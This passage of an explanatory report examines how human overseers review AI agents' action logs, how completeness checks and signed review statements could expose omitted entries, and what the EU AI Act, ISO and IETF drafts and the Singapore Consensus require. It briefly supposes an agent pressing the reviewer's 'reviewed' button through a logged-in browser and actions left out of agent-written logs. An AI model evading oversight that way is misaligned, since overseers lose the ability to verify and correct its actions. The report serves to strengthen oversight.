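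Better displays may help people find errors faster without making them more accurate overall. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of a web-browsing agent with twelve people in each. In one case, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. The last study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

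Models that point people to the important parts of a log still miss a lot. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gave eight models the records of 100 real coding sessions and asked them to find decisions the user should check. Even with software that organised the evidence, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures.

The evidence about human overseers is limited. *Atlas* had 14 participants, and *AgentGUI* (2026), which timed people answering questions about an agent's run, had eight. These studies tested whether people could understand or find what was in a record. Neither removed an entry to see whether anyone would notice, so the closest test is the volunteer panel in Dai and colleagues' experiment.

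### What the overseer's screen should show

A program should check whether a log is complete, and the overseer should see the result before reading any entries. Finding a missing number among 10,000 is trivial for a program and tedious for a person. For the law firm's log, the top of the screen could look like one of these columns:

| | Everything arrived | Entry 5 lost on the way | Email never logged |
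|---|---|---|---|
| Entries held | 1 to 8 | 1 to 4 and 6 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Gaps | None | Entry 5, requested twice | None |
| Last beacon | 10:01, highest number 8 | 10:01, highest number 8 | 10:01, highest number 7 |
| Last checkpoint | 8 entries, signed by 4 of 5 witnesses | 8 entries, signed by 4 of 5 witnesses | 7 entries, signed by 4 of 5 witnesses |
| Unmatched actions | None among outside emails | One email in the gateway's log | One email in the gateway's log |
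| Result | No omissions found up to 10:01 | Incomplete | Incomplete, or someone else sent the email |

In the last column, only the line for unmatched actions shows that anything is wrong. That line must state what the program compared. The firm has a second record of outside emails but not of opened files, so "none" without "among outside emails" would be misleading.

The program should run these checks on everything the collector holds, before any filter applies. The screen can then add "showing 3 of 8 entries" and mark each shortened field with the number of hidden characters. Such marks can increase false alarms, though. Gemini's rose by about ten points when Dai and colleagues replaced repeated text with labelled placeholders, so it's better if the overseer can open the full text with one click.

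The overseer, not the agent's operator, should run this program, because an operator who wanted to hide the email could also make the screen show no missing entries. The overseer can test both the program and the people who use it by occasionally removing a known entry from a copy of the log and seeing whether anyone responds.

### What a click on "reviewed" proves

When the collector acknowledges an entry, the recorder can delete its own copy, even if nobody has looked at the entry. Many tools also let a person mark a log as reviewed. That shouldn't delete anything, because the reviewer may have missed something that a later investigator needs.

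By itself, the click proves only that somebody or something using the reviewer's account pressed a button at a certain time. It doesn't prove that the reviewer read or understood entry 5, or that the entry was on the screen. An agent that controls a browser where the reviewer is logged in might be able to press the button itself. The firm should keep the review account out of the agent's reach and ask for a separate confirmation, such as a security key the reviewer has to touch.

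A click on "reviewed" is more informative if the reviewer's software signs a statement of what the review covered: entries 1 to 8, the log's root hash, the filter in use and any warnings on the screen. Suppose the overseer clicks at 10:03 while entry 5, which records an email, is missing, and it arrives at 10:05. The signed statement shows that the review didn't include the email, and the software should ask for another review. The operator can't later claim that the overseer approved the email, nor can the overseer deny that there was a warning about the gap.

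How long a reviewer has the log open is also some evidence of whether they read it. Someone who approves a log of 170 entries 20 seconds after opening it almost certainly didn't read it all. A longer time proves less, because the reviewer may have left the log open while doing something else. A better test is to ask the reviewer a question they could answer from the log, such as how many emails left the firm. But if the log omits the email, a reviewer who read all seven entries would answer "none", and that wrong answer would match the log.

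## What do laws and standards require of these logs?

The law requires few of the safeguards that could reveal the missing email. The main law on AI logs is the European Union's AI Act, and its logging rules don't apply yet. Most of the more detailed rules are drafts or voluntary guidance.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, every high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and monitor it in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

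Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Zhao and colleagues, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, which already fall under EU safety laws.

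Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. The law firm's contract agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III covers AI that helps courts research the law, but not AI that summarises a contract for an adviser. If the firm used the same agent to rank job applicants, the logging duties would probably apply.

Suppose this recruitment agent emails a rejection and the harness never logs it, even though the firm has a system that records events automatically and keeps every log for six months. Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't mention hash chains, sequence numbers, gaps or a second record. A regulator might argue that a log with missing or misordered events can't serve the purposes in Article 12, but the firm would have no specific rule to check its log against beforehand.

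Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of people's confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

### Two unfinished logging standards

The EU relies on standards to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. Following these standards is voluntary, but once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

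The European standards bodies' draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, was "under approval" on 29 September 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August. Its stage code marks the start of a ballot that normally takes eight weeks, so the result should come in late October. The European bodies would have to adopt the ISO standard before it could create the legal presumption.

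Zhao and colleagues criticize existing guidance, but they couldn't read the drafts of the two documents most likely to specify what an AI system's log must contain, so their criticism doesn't cover those documents.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format and maps it to both standards, but the mapping is weak evidence of what they require. The paper describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on lifecycle processes, still gives August 2026 as the date for the AI Act's logging duties, and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

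### What the IETF drafts require

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, also hosts several drafts on agents' logs. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody updates or replaces it. A draft creates no legal duty. Its "MUST" requirements apply only to people who choose to implement it, although a customer could write them into a contract.

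A draft gains standing when a working group, a committee on one subject, adopts it. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but it can still change any of it. A group on how programs prove their identity to one another adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). In September, the group's own draft, AI Identity Management System (AIMS), replaced it.

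AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records that let someone later reconstruct what an agent did and what permissions it had. Each record must contain at least seven fields. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, lists the following in its summary of the earlier proposal: the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the resource, the decision and an identifier that links related records. Zhao and colleagues found that the AIMS fields include the action requested, but not the details that determine its effect. A record could meet the minimum by showing that the agent had permission to send an email, without showing the recipient. OWASP, a security organisation, recommends logging such details.

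Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is much more detailed but has less standing. It is an individual draft, so no working group has endorsed it, and the label "Standards Track" on its front page shows only what Sharif hopes it will become. The second version appeared on 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its main rules are these:

- Each record contains the hash of the previous one. Signatures are optional.
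- The records of a session form one chain, and their timestamps can't run backwards. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path needs its own session.
- In a high-risk system, the recorder must write a record before the agent changes anything outside itself, for example by sending a message, and another record afterwards. The first version, from March, had no such rule.
- If a crash prevents the recorder from writing a record, it must add one that documents the gap when the agent resumes.
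- Once an outside authority has certified the agent's identity, a separate component such as a gateway *should* write the records. Below that level, the agent may write its own log.

The rule on gaps helps only if the recorder detects that it missed something, so if a harness leaves the email out of its log, the log still conforms. A separate recorder is only recommended, so an operator can choose not to use one.

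Sharif's privacy rules require records to contain a hash of a tool call's parameters and forbid including the parameters themselves, so an overseer can't, for example, read an email's recipient from the record.

If privacy law requires the firm to erase a record, the format replaces it with a "tombstone" that holds the original's hash, and verifiers accept the resulting break in the chain. But tombstones don't require a new signature, so anyone who can write to the file could replace an entry with a tombstone that cites a privacy request. The overseer couldn't tell from the log whether anyone had made that request.

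*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), another individual draft, lists completeness among the things a valid log proves, but defines it as the absence of insertions and deletions in the chain, which is only integrity. Even that integrity is partial, because in the March version each record's hash covers its number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash, but not the action's inputs or outputs. Somebody could change the recipient in entry 5 and every hash would still match.

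Other drafts disagree about independence. *VAP Framework* (2026) aims for "provably complete" audit trails for high-impact systems. In its introduction, an IETF draft on evidence of agents' actions similarly aims to make omissions detectable and to let outsiders verify the evidence without the operator's cooperation. Another IETF draft, which describes a general architecture for auditing agents, makes independent logging optional.

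### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on priorities for AI safety research, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles. One is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a task and afterwards.

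Under this principle, developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should make the logs tamper-evident and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their logs consistent.

None of this is binding. Bengio and colleagues also describe regulators and standards bodies as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The passages they quote support only part of that description, and none mentions tamper-evidence. The OECD's AI principles concern traceability, a Chinese safety framework requires operational logs, Chinese advice on the OpenClaw agent recommends a "complete" system for auditing logs, and Article 12 requires automatic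 recording.

Bengio and colleagues also cite an OpenAI proposal to give users a ledger of an agent's actions, and suggest building such ledgers on top of the operator's internal logs. Users could check the ledger, but it would omit any email the agent sent that was missing from the internal log.

### The requirements compared

| Instrument | Status | Recording | Integrity | Order | Completeness | Independent record |
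|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Required for high-risk systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | The standard's subject | Final text pending | Final text pending | Final text pending | Final text pending |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft under approval | The standard's subject | Final text pending | Final text pending | Final text pending | Final text pending |
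| AIMS | Working-group draft | Required | Required | Implied by the aim of reconstructing behaviour | No field reveals an unrecorded action | Not required |
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft | Required | Required | Required | Only gaps the recorder knows about | Recommended for agents with a certified identity |
| Stone's AIVS | Individual draft | Required | Required, but inputs and outputs are unprotected | Required | Claimed, but only for entries in the chain | Not required |
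| Singapore Consensus | Voluntary guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Implied by the aim of reconstructing decisions | Enough to reconstruct decisions | Not mentioned |

### How specific should the rules be?

Zhao and colleagues object that the guidance they read covers what a system should record, but not which records would show whether a particular claim is true or who should write them. They call a claim auditable only if, before anyone judges it, it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. For example, "A person approves every external email" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

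One proposal is for standards to have each operator name a second recorder, besides the agent, for every class of consequential action, and routinely compare the two records. Another is to tie each approval to the exact details of the action, such as the recipient. A third is to have operators document which version of each control, such as an approval gate, was in force. NIST's current draft on AI documentation leaves such controls to future work.

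The case for technology-neutral rules is that one law has to cover very different systems. A requirement to keep mail gateway logs would be useless for a medical device that sends no email. Methods also change faster than laws. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the final Article 12 doesn't. The main logging standards are still unfinished five years after the proposal, so that requirement could have left providers with nothing to conform to. Stone reports that NIST deliberately avoided prescribing formats in its AI risk management framework.

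A detailed rule can also be wrong. If a regulator had required the March version of AIVS, it would have approved logs in which anyone with access to the file could change an email's recipient undetected. Requiring a second record would be hard on a small firm with nobody independent to run it, and would create another copy of confidential material.

These are good reasons not to write a log format into law, but they don't justify leaving out who has to write the records. A rule can require a second writer without choosing the technology, so one operator might name a mail gateway and another a payment processor. Enforcement would be harder, because an operator could name a gateway that the agent's own team runs or one that the agent can bypass. The rule would also have to require that the second writer be independent of that team and that the agent be unable to bypass it, and somebody would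 have to check both.

Zhao and colleagues haven't tested whether their method leads auditors to better verdicts. They propose a trial that would start with complete records containing known violations. Experimenters would then delete fields, whole records or the independent record, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, which could be "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues also advise buyers to ask any vendor advertising "tamper-proof logs" which record the agent does not write. Buyers can use this part of the method before any standard requires it.
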